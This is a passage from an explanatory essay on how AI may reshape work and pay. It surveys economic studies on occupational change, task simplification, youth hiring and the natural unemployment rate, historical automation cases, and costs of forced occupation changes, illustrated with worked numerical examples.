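*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result about inequality. In its model, AI can affect a task in three ways: augmentation makes everyone faster at it, automation gives it to a machine, and simplification lowers the skill it requires.

Their workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal). A worker's wage equals the value of what they produce minus the cost of the machines that do the automated tasks. Higher skills raise output in any task, but a worker whose skill falls short of a task's requirement loses output. For one skill, the worker produces this fraction of what they would without the shortfall:

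exp(−0.044 × gap²)

Simplifying a task helps less skilled workers most. The skill gap is how far a worker falls short of the task's requirement, on a scale from 1 to 7. A worker one point short loses about 4% of their output on the task, and a worker two points short loses about 16%. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was two points short produces 14% more, while a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing.

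Althoff and Reichardt fitted the model to a survey that followed Americans from age 25 until as late as 2022, with occupations sorted into 93 groups. They estimated that moving to another group costs a worker the equivalent of 29% of their wage. They then had language models rate how AI could affect each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do 22.4% of tasks by itself, and the most common change in a skill requirement is a drop of one point.

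Average wages in this scenario rise by about 28% in the long run. Augmentation adds about 22% and automation about 8%, while simplification subtracts about 3%. Simplification makes people more productive immediately, but workers in the model learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability, so they learn less when tasks become easier.

Simplification is also the reason inequality falls. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, whereas without simplification it would rise slightly. Some of the largest increases in employment are in occupations whose average pay falls relative to others, such as engineering, because less skilled people can now enter them. Their entry can lower the average even if no individual's pay falls.

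These gains depend heavily on how costly AI is to adopt. Althoff and Reichardt also ran a version of their model in which adopting AI costs between 22% and 28% of a worker's output, with the highest cost for those who learn most slowly. The average wage gain then shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, and the fall in the 90–10 ratio shrinks from 24% to 15%. They estimated the costs from surveys of AI use at work in 2024. The costs have probably fallen since, so the 0.3% is more useful as a warning that gains may be small at first than as a long-run forecast.

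The two models' results on inequality differ partly because they measure it differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger look only at pay gaps between occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt also count gaps among people who do the same job, which simplification narrows. Althoff and Reichardt also set the elasticity between occupations at 1.57. At that value, a 10% increase in workers affects pay almost twice as much as a 10% increase in productivity in the bookkeeping formula. A higher elasticity would give productivity more weight.

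Job advertisements offer some evidence that simplification is real. Althoff and Reichardt found that in occupations where they predicted more simplification, employers' use of specialist vocabulary followed the same trend as in other occupations until 2022, then fell sharply. By early 2026, occupations with predicted simplification one standard deviation higher had seen their use of specialist vocabulary fall by 0.4 standard deviations relative to others. But employers who write simpler advertisements haven't necessarily hired less qualified workers.

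The wage model also predicts moves between broad occupational groups better than moves between specialisations. Among people who changed occupation, the predicted and actual patterns of moves had a correlation of 0.56 across 22 broad groups, but only 0.20 across narrower ones. Like the basic task model, the wage model leaves out unemployment, so its estimates of wage gains omit much of what a displaced worker could lose.

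### What happens to the people already there

Koca (2025) points out in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* that a worker who escapes AI by changing occupation competes with the people already in the new one. In the bookkeeping example without a productivity gain, suppose the 100 entrants are clerks who used to earn $22 an hour. Each entrant gains $6.15 an hour, or $615 in total, while the 1,000 existing bookkeepers lose about $1.85 an hour each, or $1,850 in total.

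The objection is right about the bookkeepers, but it leaves out the workers who remain clerks. Suppose there were 1,000 clerks and demand for them has the same elasticity. When 100 leave, pay for the other 900 rises from $22.00 to about $23.60 an hour, a combined gain of about $1,440 an hour. Workers as a whole then come out about $200 an hour ahead, and customers pay less for bookkeeping. Easier entry mostly takes money from people whose skills used to be scarce, so it benefits some workers and hurts others.

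Koca used German records from 1998 to 2021 to sort employees into two generalist and two specialist types, according to how their pay and moves varied across 34 occupational groups. Generalists do about equally well in many occupations. In a simulated AI shock, they gained relative to specialists, because a specialist who moves gives up the advantage that made the old job worthwhile. For example, a translator who is unusually good only at translation would be in a weak position, while a computer scientist who would also make a good engineer could switch to engineering. Koca doesn't estimate the losses of existing workers separately.

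Wages rise overall in Koca's simulation, mainly because of his assumptions. He assumes that AI does the automated tasks instantly and for free, and that workers spend all the time they save on the remaining tasks. If AI automates a share *m* of an occupation's tasks, its workers become 1/(1 − *m*) times as productive. Workers in finance and accounting, where *m* is 0.61, become more than 2.5 times as productive. Koca also assumes that customers readily buy more as prices fall, so the largest movement of workers is into business, law and administration, the group most exposed to AI.

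Other assumptions can turn the gains into losses. In a Danish study by Smeets, Tian and Traiberman, lower-income workers end up worse off in absolute terms. Koca thinks the main reason their results differ from his is that they assume one sector's output is a poor substitute for another's, so demand for a good rises little when it gets cheaper.

### Current workers or the next generation

All these models allow people to change occupation mid-career. Real economies can also adjust as older workers retire and younger ones choose different occupations. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared two episodes in the United States, the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900 and the spread of information and communication technology after 1980.

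The census data cover men aged 16 to 64 in about 200 narrow occupations for the first episode and 310 for the second. An occupation counted as more exposed if more of its workers were in the industries that used the new technology most. Exposure here means rising demand for an occupation, whereas the AI scores don't specify whether demand rises or falls.

Employment in occupations tied to manufacturing grew quickly between 1900 and 1920. Workers over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger workers, whose response over 40 years was only 21% larger. After 1980, pay rose within a decade in the occupations that used computers most, but their share of employment didn't increase until after 2000. Almost all of that growth came from younger workers. Employers were already paying more, so demand had clearly risen early, and the delay must have been in the supply of people who could do the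 work.

Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. The growing factory occupations involved tasks similar to those in the rest of the economy, while the computer-intensive ones didn't. When experienced workers can't move into the growing occupations, pay there rises further, which gives young people a stronger reason to train for them.

One weakness of the age comparison is that everyone in the "older" group at the end of the second episode was in their twenties or younger in 1980, so the final figures don't describe people who already had long careers when computers arrived. But the study also followed people by year of birth and got the same result. The lack of good data on the tasks people did in 1900 is a more serious problem. Adão and colleagues had to assume that the occupations with the most manual or mental work in 1980 also had the most in 1900.

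This result fits well with the French one. Computers first created demand for skills that few experienced workers had. By the 2010s, some of those skills had become common in ordinary jobs and were making it easier to move between them. The same technology can therefore keep current workers out of new occupations in one period and help them enter new ones in another.

Which of these cases generative AI resembles depends on whether the growing work requires skills far from those workers already have or AI supplies most of the skills needed. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that AI supplies most of them, and find that 80% of the effect arrives within nine years. If people work for about 40 years, newcomers would replace less than a quarter of the workforce in those nine years, so existing workers would have to make most of the moves.

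Young workers may also lose their usual way into an occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite several studies in which employment or hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) explain that this could matter for decades because junior work is valuable partly as training for more demanding and better-paid work, and automating it may interrupt that training. AI might then make a senior job easier to do while removing the junior job that used to lead to it.

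A worker's current pay doesn't reflect a lower chance of promotion. Brookings describes a measure called "career value" that does. It is the lifetime earnings a worker can expect from their occupation and local labour market, including the later moves that the job makes possible. Suppose a junior job pays $35,000 a year and gives a 50% chance of moving after five years to a senior job that pays $55,000, which the worker would then hold for 15 years. That chance adds $150,000 to the worker's expected earnings, before discounting for the wait. If automation of the senior job cuts the chance to 25%, the junior worker loses $75,000 in expected earnings, even though their current pay and duties stay the same.

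Research described in UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, suggests that stepping-stone jobs, the ones that lead to better positions, have become scarcer because of automation. A worker can therefore lose access to better occupations even if machines can't do any part of their current job.

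## How employees adjust within the same job

An employee's work can change while their employer and job title stay the same. Suppose Jonas, a claims clerk at an insurance company, spends 30 hours a week typing in claims and 10 hours on the phone with customers. His employer then buys software that reads the claims, and he now spends 10 hours a week checking its entries and 30 on the phone. He has dropped typing and added checking without changing occupation.

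Most labour statistics would not show this change, because they sort people by occupation and Jonas is still a claims clerk. They can also record the change at the wrong time. If his employer changes his job title to customer service representative two years later, he will appear to change occupation in a month when his work stays the same.

The Current Population Survey is a partial exception. Each month, its interviewers ask people who still have the same employer whether their activities at work have changed.

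### More changes of duties, fewer changes of employer

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo used these answers from 2012 to May 2026 to compare workers with different exposure to language models. They sorted workers into four groups by the share of their occupation's tasks that is exposed. The most exposed group, with at least 75% of tasks exposed, makes up about 4% of the labour force and includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry keyers. The least exposed group, with less than 25% of tasks exposed, makes up about a third and includes cooks and cleaners.

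A separate measure of adoption is the share of an industry's job advertisements that ask for skills in AI or machine learning. It covers whole industries because the people who install a technology often aren't the ones it affects. For example, a firm might hire software engineers to build a chatbot that replaces customer service staff. Some advertisements mention AI only to warn applicants that software will read their applications, which inflates the measure. But firms in industries that score high on it also tend to report more AI use in a Census Bureau survey.

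After late 2022, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the top exposure group, compared with 0.6 points in the next group and 0.4 in the two lower ones. Most of the difference arose because unemployed people in the top group became less likely to find work in a given month. The rate at which employed people lost their jobs rose only slightly more than in the other groups. People with jobs also changed employers less often in every group, with the steepest decline in the top one.

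Changes in activities within a job moved in the opposite direction. About 1.1% of workers reported one each month, on average over the whole period, regardless of their exposure. Rates were similar across the exposure groups through 2024, then began rising faster in the most exposed group. Ahn and Carollo give no figure for the rise, but their chart shows every group below 2% a month, so it can't be much more than one percentage point. Even a small monthly rise adds up over a year. If every worker has the same chance of a change, a monthly rate of 1.1% affects about 12 workers in 100 over a year, and a rate of 1.5% affects about 17.

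Ahn and Carollo conclude that firms are reorganising tasks among their existing staff. That is plausible, but AI may not be the reason. When an employer stops replacing people who leave, the remaining staff have to take over their duties. Hiring fell most in the most exposed occupations, so these inherited duties would raise the rate of changed activities there even if AI did none of the work. The survey can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't record what changed or why.

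Pay growth suggests weaker demand for exposed workers. Before language models spread, workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had hourly pay growth about 0.8 percentage points faster per year, allowing for age, education and industry. Afterwards the advantage was about 0.4 points.

### New tasks in Danish workplaces

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations what had changed. The occupations included accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The late 2024 round of the survey received about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the responses to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation.

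Even where employers didn't encourage chatbots, provide them or offer training, 41% of workers had used one for work, compared with 93% where employers did all three.

Among chatbot users whose employers had done nothing, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology, compared with about 17% where employers had acted. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure that AI was used ethically and within the rules, and about a quarter involved fitting the tools into the workplace. Legal professionals, for instance, wrote policies on how colleagues could use AI.

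About 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported that AI had created new work for them, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

None of this had a visible effect on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users up to December 2024, and could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people with new tasks. This method would not detect a general fall in the value of clerical work.

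Chatbot users were, however, more likely to have changed occupation. By the end of 2024, they were working more in their latest occupation than non-users were, by an average of about 4% of a full-time job. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. If 4 in 100 users gained 12% each, average earnings would rise by only about 0.5%, well within the 2% margin. The chatbots may not have caused the switches, since people who are keen to get ahead may be quicker to try new tools.

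The survey sampled people who were working in exposed occupations, so it can show who moved into those occupations but misses people who had already left, such as a copywriter who became a nurse.

### Tasks from other people's occupations

Employees also use AI to try work that someone else used to do. Chin and Richmond call this "task crossover". It accounted for 43.5% of the occupation-specific ChatGPT messages they examined, or 16.8% of all work messages.

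Workers who asked ChatGPT about tasks outside their own field most often asked about marketing and engineering. They rarely asked about design, although designers often asked about other fields. Among moderate ChatGPT users, messages about other fields were slightly more common in the smallest workspaces (18.9% of messages) than in the largest (16.3%), perhaps because some people in small firms have no specialist to ask.

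Counting messages doesn't show how much someone's job has changed. Chin and Richmond point out that a message doesn't represent an hour of work or a finished project, and they couldn't see whether anyone used the answers. Message counts probably also overstate the share of unfamiliar work, because people ask for help with things they find hard. Suppose a marketer spends 38 hours a week on marketing, sending a message every two hours, and two hours repairing the company's website, sending ten messages an hour. The repair takes 5% of her time but accounts for 20 of her 39 messages. There is also no comparable figure from before ChatGPT, when she might have searched the web for the same instructions.

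OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that over a quarter of the work that people in business functions did with Codex, the company's coding agent, was engineering or coding. This figure may overstate how much of their overall work is coding, since people who open a coding tool are likely to have some coding to do.

Clients on Upwork have started to buy tasks in new combinations. Chin and colleagues found that the unusual pairs of tasks in AI-related job posts mostly joined an AI task to an older one, such as generating video with AI and adding motion graphics. They warn against concluding that AI has led clients to recombine older tasks with each other.

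AI-related projects also seem to be larger. Their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same subcategory and month, but their posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. On hourly projects, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. An employee whose job grows this way might be busier without earning more per hour.

Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. OpenAI sells the tool people use to broaden their work, and Upwork earns money when clients keep hiring freelancers. The figures may well be right, but outside researchers can't easily check them against private messages and internal records.

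### Different tasks or different jobs

Job advertisements give a rough idea of how much adjustment happens within jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to rate how exposed the tasks listed in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 were to generative AI. They then measured how much of the change in average exposure came from employers advertising different jobs, and how much came from employers listing different tasks for jobs in the same occupation, industry and level of seniority.

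Suppose half of all advertisements are for clerks, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for carers, with 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, only 40% are for clerks, and their exposure has fallen to 0.7, so the average is 0.4. Alone, the shift from clerks to carers would have lowered the average by 0.06, and the change in clerks' tasks by 0.05. The total fall is 0.10 instead of 0.11 because the change in tasks applies to 40% of advertisements rather than half.

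In the real data, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, and changes in tasks within the same kind of job accounted for 39.5%. The rest came from the two changes happening together. For senior positions, the change was mostly in which jobs employers advertised.

A researcher who looked only at occupations would therefore miss much of the adjustment. But job advertisements describe the person an employer wants to hire next, not what current staff do. Jonas's new duties would appear in an advertisement only if his employer sought another claims clerk, and an employer can stop listing a task that its clerks still perform.

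### Why a higher share of career changers can mean fewer of them

Other evidence seems to show that more people are changing occupation after all. Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) reports that about 38.5% of people who changed jobs in 2025 moved to a different category of work, such as from engineering to finance, compared with 35% in 2019. These are shares of job changers, not of all workers. In this example, the two shares are Revelio's and the other numbers are invented:

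| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Workers who change jobs | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Share of job changers who change category | 35% | 38.5% |
| Workers who change category | 700 | 616 |
| Share of all workers who change category | 7.0% | 6.2% |

Although 84 fewer people have changed category, the share of job changers who do so has risen because moves within a category have fallen faster, from 1,300 to 984. Given Revelio's shares, the number of people who change category falls whenever the rate of job changing drops by more than about 9%.

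It may well have dropped by that much. Revelio Labs describes a market with little hiring or firing, and Ahn and Carollo found that people in every exposure group were changing employers less often. Revelio's figure is therefore compatible with most workers staying with their employers.

About 28% of the career changes that Revelio Labs counted happened within the same company. Some of these could involve people like Jonas, whose job titles eventually change to match their work. The Current Population Survey might record such a person as having new activities, while Revelio records a change of career.

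### Who gains when a job's tasks change

When a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, workers have more time for the rest, so the effect on their pay depends on which tasks they are good at. Freund and Mann (2025) model this in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. They assume that tasks come in bundles, so anyone who takes a job has to do all of its tasks, including those they are bad at.

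Suppose clerks in Jonas's office spend half their time on records and half with customers, and their pay equals the value of what they produce. Then software takes over the records, and they spend all their time with customers:

| Worker | Hourly value, records | Hourly value, customers | Pay as a clerk, before | Pay as a clerk, after | Pay in best other job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kofi | $30 | $20 | $25 | $20 | $22 |
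| Lena | $20 | $30 | $25 | $30 | $22 |
| Mateo | $10 | $32 | $21 | $32 | $23 |

Kofi was a good clerk because he was fast with records. He now leaves for his other job option and loses $3 an hour. Lena stays and gains $5. Mateo used to work elsewhere because he was very bad with records, but he now becomes a clerk and gains $9.

The average pay of clerks rises from $25 to $31, although one of the two original clerks is worse off. Looking only at the average would make automation seem good for clerks. Freund and Mann found the same pattern in their projections, where average pay rises in the most exposed occupations largely because different people end up working in them.

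To make these projections, they had to estimate how good people are at different tasks, which no survey measures directly. They grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 categories and used the work histories of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their engineering wage shows how well they code. Economists both code and write, so the person's wage as an economist then shows how well they write.

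In the projections, office workers who excelled at processing information lose the most, and people who move into the occupations those workers held gain the most. In a 2026 version by Freund and Mann, the prices of what each occupation produces can also change. Moderate exposure then helps workers on average, while high exposure harms them. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable.

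These are projections, not observed changes in pay. They also assume that someone like Mateo can get hired, but hiring has been falling in many exposed occupations.

### Young people whom employers never hire

An occupation can shrink simply because fewer newcomers enter it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found signs of this in records from the American payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models.

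Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

This gap came from differences in hiring, not from employers dismissing young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The rate at which workers switched between more and less exposed occupations also changed little, which suggests that few existing workers responded by changing occupation.

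Growth in less exposed occupations offset much of the lost employment. At the start, about 57% of these young workers were in the two most exposed groups, so the losses and gains together left the age group's total employment about 2% lower. Total employment at the same firms grew by about 6%.

A graduate who fails to get a first job as a programmer hasn't dropped programming work, because she never did it. Official statistics don't count her as a displaced worker either. If she takes a restaurant job instead, payroll records may show another young person in an occupation less exposed to automation, but not that she had planned to be a programmer.

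Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Young people's employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one, but comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the gap to about 9 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The smaller gap could mean that the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, or that AI mostly affects the work graduates do. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data, which include few small firms.

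The Danish evidence makes it harder to blame AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. If chatbots were doing the work of junior staff, employment should have fallen most at those workplaces. The comparison isn't decisive, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI might still stop hiring juniors if it expects to need fewer of them soon or is losing customers to firms that have adopted it. The Danish data also end in 2024, and the American shortfall has grown since.

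### The natural rate of unemployment

Slower hiring also hurts experienced people who lose their jobs, because they take longer to find new ones. Ahn and Carollo estimate what this has done to the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain if the economy were in neither a boom nor a slump. They start from a standard formula:

natural rate = s / (s + f)

Here *s* is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find work each month, both with temporary ups and downs removed. Workers with above-average exposure in industries with above-average adoption make up about 24% of the labour force. Since 2012, *s* has averaged 0.7% and *f* 22.9% for this group, which gives an unemployment rate of about 3.0%. If *f* fell to 20%, the group's rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points to about 3.4%, which would raise the national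 rate by about 0.1 points.

Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since late 2022, or roughly 340,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million. About 0.12 points came from workers highly exposed to AI in industries that use it heavily, and another 0.05 from exposed workers in industries that use it less. Most of the remainder came from workers with low exposure in industries with low adoption, probably for other reasons, such as immigration.

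The margin of error is wide, and Ahn and Carollo treat the result as a sign that the natural rate may have risen, not as a precise measurement. They also had to choose in advance how long a temporary slump lasts, and used a cycle of about three years. If technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and took longer than that to recover, the method could misclassify the slump as a lasting change.

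A second method gives a rise of between 0.09 and 0.14 points. It assumes that unemployment rises when some people's chances of finding work pull away from others':

rise in unemployment ≈ U × D / (α × f × √(2π))

U is the starting unemployment rate, here 4%, and *f* is again the monthly chance of finding work, here 30%. D is the extra spread in people's chances due to AI, which Ahn and Carollo put at 0.8 percentage points. The elasticity α is the percentage by which hiring rises when vacancies rise by 1%. The formula gives 0.14 points if α is 0.3 and 0.09 points if α is 0.5.

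This only weakly confirms the first estimate, because Ahn and Carollo predicted each person's chances instead of measuring them directly. They based the predictions on exposure, adoption, age, education and other characteristics, using the same weights in every month. The predictions therefore spread apart when AI skills become much more common in some industries' job advertisements than in others', even if people's actual chances stay the same.

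Part of the rise may also be temporary. In the first half of 2026, job-finding began to recover among workers with high exposure and high adoption, and vacancies per unemployed person rose.

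## What a forced change of occupation costs

A worker who loses a job when hiring is slow may have to take work in another occupation, whereas someone who still has a job can wait and change occupation only for a better offer.

Suppose 100 people change occupation in a year. Sixty choose to move and gain 10% in pay, while 40 are forced to move and lose 20%. The average change is a 2% loss, although nobody's pay changed by that amount. If hiring then slows and only 30 people choose to move while 40 are still forced to, the average loss grows to about 7%, even though the pay change for each kind of move stays the same.

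It can be just as misleading to compare people who move with people who stay. Suppose typists earn $20 an hour until word processors cut their pay to $16. Three typists could all become cashiers:

| Typist | Pay as a cashier | What happens | Loss per hour |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Nadia | $18 | Chooses to become a cashier | $2 |
| Omar | $14 | Stays a typist | $4 |
| Petra | $14 | Loses her job and becomes a cashier | $6 |

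Moving halved Nadia's loss, and Petra had no choice but to move. The two lost an average of $4, the same as Omar, so a researcher who compared only these figures might wrongly conclude that moving makes no difference.

The example follows a model by Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*. Its central equation is

average loss = loss from staying − *p* × (loss from staying − loss from moving)

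where *p* is the share of people who move. If Petra had kept her job, only Nadia would have moved, and the average loss would have been 4 − ⅓ × (4 − 2), or about $3.33. As long as nobody loses a job involuntarily, people who move can't lose more than they would have by staying, because otherwise they would stay. Once people like Petra have to move, that no longer holds.

### Swedish workers in declining occupations

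Edin and colleagues followed almost 880,000 Swedes aged 25 to 36 who had jobs in 1985. They classed an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. These occupations included typists, telephone operators, machine fitters and seamstresses. About 13% of Swedish employees worked in them, and 8% worked in those whose decline the researchers could link to new technology.

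Over 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned about 5% less than people of the same sex, age, education, initial pay and county whose occupations didn't decline. Compared only with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned about 2% less. The narrower comparison is fairer, but it also covers smaller falls in employment, so it may miss part of the loss.

Some of the lost earnings came from time out of work. Workers in declining occupations spent about six months less in work over the whole period, or two months less on the narrower comparison. Unemployment accounted for roughly a third of the lost time and government retraining for just under a tenth. Since earnings fell by a larger percentage than time in work, people must also have earned less while they were working. Among those aged 37 to 48 in 1985, early retirement explained about half of the lost time.

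The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation fared much worse than average, losing 8% to 11% of their earnings and more than a year of work. Registered unemployment and government retraining account for only about a fifth of that lost time. The rest could be unregistered job search, private training or time out of the labour force, which the records don't cover.

Many people left the declining occupations. By 2013, only 29% of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation, and a decline roughly halved the chance of staying. These figures use a classification of 172 occupations and count people who had stopped working as leavers. Low earners were more likely to leave than middle earners, and high earners may have been too. That would make sense if low earners left because they lost their jobs, like Petra, and high earners left because they had good alternatives, like Nadia.

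Edin and colleagues found no evidence that people who stayed in a declining occupation did significantly worse than those who left. This doesn't mean that moving was pointless, as the three typists show.

The average losses in Sweden are smaller than those other researchers have found after mass layoffs. When an occupation shrinks over decades, employers can stop replacing people who retire, and many workers can find a new job before they leave the old one. Swedish retraining may have helped too, although an earlier version of the study found similarly modest losses in the United States, with less precise estimates. The gap in annual earnings widened during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s, when other jobs were harder to find. Edin and colleagues warn that losses could be larger if machine learning replaces occupations faster.

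The 2% to 5% loss is relative to workers in other occupations, who probably gained from new technology, so the absolute loss may have been smaller. But people who left declining occupations may have pushed down pay in similar ones, which would make the estimated loss too small. When the researchers left out groups of occupations in which only some were declining, the estimate rose to between 3% and 6%.

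Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, also found that the effect of a move on pay depends on the worker's ability. He followed American workers from the 1970s to the 2000s, as computers took over routine work such as bookkeeping and machine operation. More able workers tended to leave routine jobs for professional and managerial ones, and their pay grew faster than that of workers who stayed. Less able workers tended to move into manual service jobs, where they took a pay cut at first but tended to make it up over the following decade. These averages, too, combine chosen and forced moves.

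### Telephone operators and the dial

American telephone operators had much less time to adjust. In the early 1900s, operators, most of them young women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the national network, so that callers could dial for themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies cities of up to 100,000 people, where the change usually happened all at once. The number of young women working as operators in those cities fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the change.

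To see what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross linked census records ten years apart, using family trees to follow women who changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that didn't, and compared each operator with similar working women in her neighbourhood.

Telephone operators in cities that switched to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later than operators in cities that had not switched. Moves into other jobs at telephone companies offset only about 1 point of this difference.

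Among women operators over 25, the dial put about 13 in every 100 out of the occupation and left about 7 in 100 with no job at all ten years later. It may also have led a few more of the unmarried women in this group to marry, but the evidence is weak. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain among younger operators.

Former operators who still had jobs were about 10 percentage points more likely than operators in cities without dial to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5% less. The census didn't ask about income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross measured each occupation's pay by the median for women working in it that year. The 5% therefore leaves out pay cuts within an occupation, shorter hours and any time out of work between censuses.

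The average fall in pay also understates the loss to women whom the dial forced to move, since many operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. Among those still working, the dial caused about 11 in 100 to change occupation or industry. If these women accounted for the whole fall in pay, each would have moved to an occupation that paid about 40% less. The true figure is probably smaller, because women who would have left anyway may also have ended up in worse jobs.

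A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, describes the first year after the change. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, the telephone company had re-employed 18, and 33 worked in other industries, most often in shops and offices. The other 27 had apparently found neither kind of work. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less than before.

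Young women who reached working age after their city switched to dial telephones were as likely to have jobs as those who came before them, and more of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. The harm fell on women who were already telephone operators, so it would barely show in a city's employment figures for young women.

Automation now often comes to one firm at a time instead of a whole city. In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen and colleagues (2019) studied Dutch firms between 2000 and 2016. They compared workers at firms that had just spent unusually large amounts on automation of any kind with workers at firms that did so later. People already working at the automating firms lost income, mainly because they spent more days out of work. Their daily pay changed little. Older workers lost the most, and some retired early.

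### When the old occupation needs new skills

Technology can make job loss more expensive even in an occupation that isn't shrinking. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) studied displaced American workers aged 25 to 65. For each occupation, they measured how much the share of job advertisements listing computer or software skills rose between 2007 and 2017. Occupations with large increases, such as architecture, were no more likely to shrink than others, and their average pay grew faster.

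Braxton and Taska found that workers earned about 3.4% less after losing a job for each additional standard deviation by which their occupation's software requirements had increased. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the overall decline in earnings after job loss. Increases in demand for social or manual skills had no comparable effect.

The losses were similar for men and women, for older and younger workers, and for people with more and less education. They were also similar for people who had been unemployed for seven weeks or less and for those unemployed longer. This suggests that workers had fallen behind while still in their old jobs, and not just while looking for new ones.

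Braxton and Taska attribute the extra losses to workers who changed occupation. New jobs in the old occupation required skills these workers didn't have, so they took lower-paid work that used the skills they had. Nearly 80% of movers from the occupations where software requirements rose fastest went to occupations that used less software, compared with about 30% of movers from the occupations where they rose slowest. Part of this contrast may be automatic, since workers leaving an occupation that already used a lot of software have more occupations to move to that use less.

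The average can hide larger losses among workers who change occupation, since people who have the new skills may find better-paid jobs in their old occupation. Braxton and Taska measured earnings in the new job, so the 3.4% figure leaves out wages lost during unemployment. It also excludes people who retired or never found another job.

### Near and far moves

Part of a worker's pay rewards skills that other occupations may not use. Using German employment records, Gathmann and Schönberg found that people's pay in their old occupation predicted their pay in the new one better when the two involved similar tasks. Workers apparently keep much of the value of their skills when they move to an occupation with similar tasks, and lose more of it the more the tasks differ.

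Suppose Rosa, a claims adjuster, earns $30 an hour. She could earn $18 of this in almost any job, and the other $12 rewards skills she learned in claims. Then she loses her job. Loan processing is a near move that would use 75% of those skills, while hotel reception is a far one that would use 25%. In either job, her pay would rise by $1.50 an hour each year until she was back at $30. At 2,000 hours of work a year, her losses would be:

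| | Loan processing | Hotel reception |
|---|---:|---:|
| Months without work | 2 | 6 |
| Starting pay per hour | $27 | $21 |
| Years below her old pay | 2 | 6 |
| Pay lost while out of work | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Pay lost while catching up | $9,000 | $63,000 |
| Total loss | $19,000 | $93,000 |

The initial pay cut is three times as large after the far move, but the total loss is almost five times as large because Rosa's pay also takes longer to recover. If she were 60, she might retire before it recovered, or decide that looking for another job wasn't worth it.

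The cost of a move depends on what the new occupation pays as well as how distant it is from the old one. If hotel reception paid everyone $8 more an hour, Rosa would start at $29 and be better off there than in loan processing. Moving to a distant occupation that pays well can therefore cost less than moving to a similar one that pays poorly. Getting hired is difficult, though, because employers in well-paid occupations usually want skills that a newcomer from a distant field doesn't have.

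### Where call-centre workers go

Call-centre workers often move to similar occupations, but most of these moves don't seem to protect their pay. Worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Employment had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after growing continuously since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

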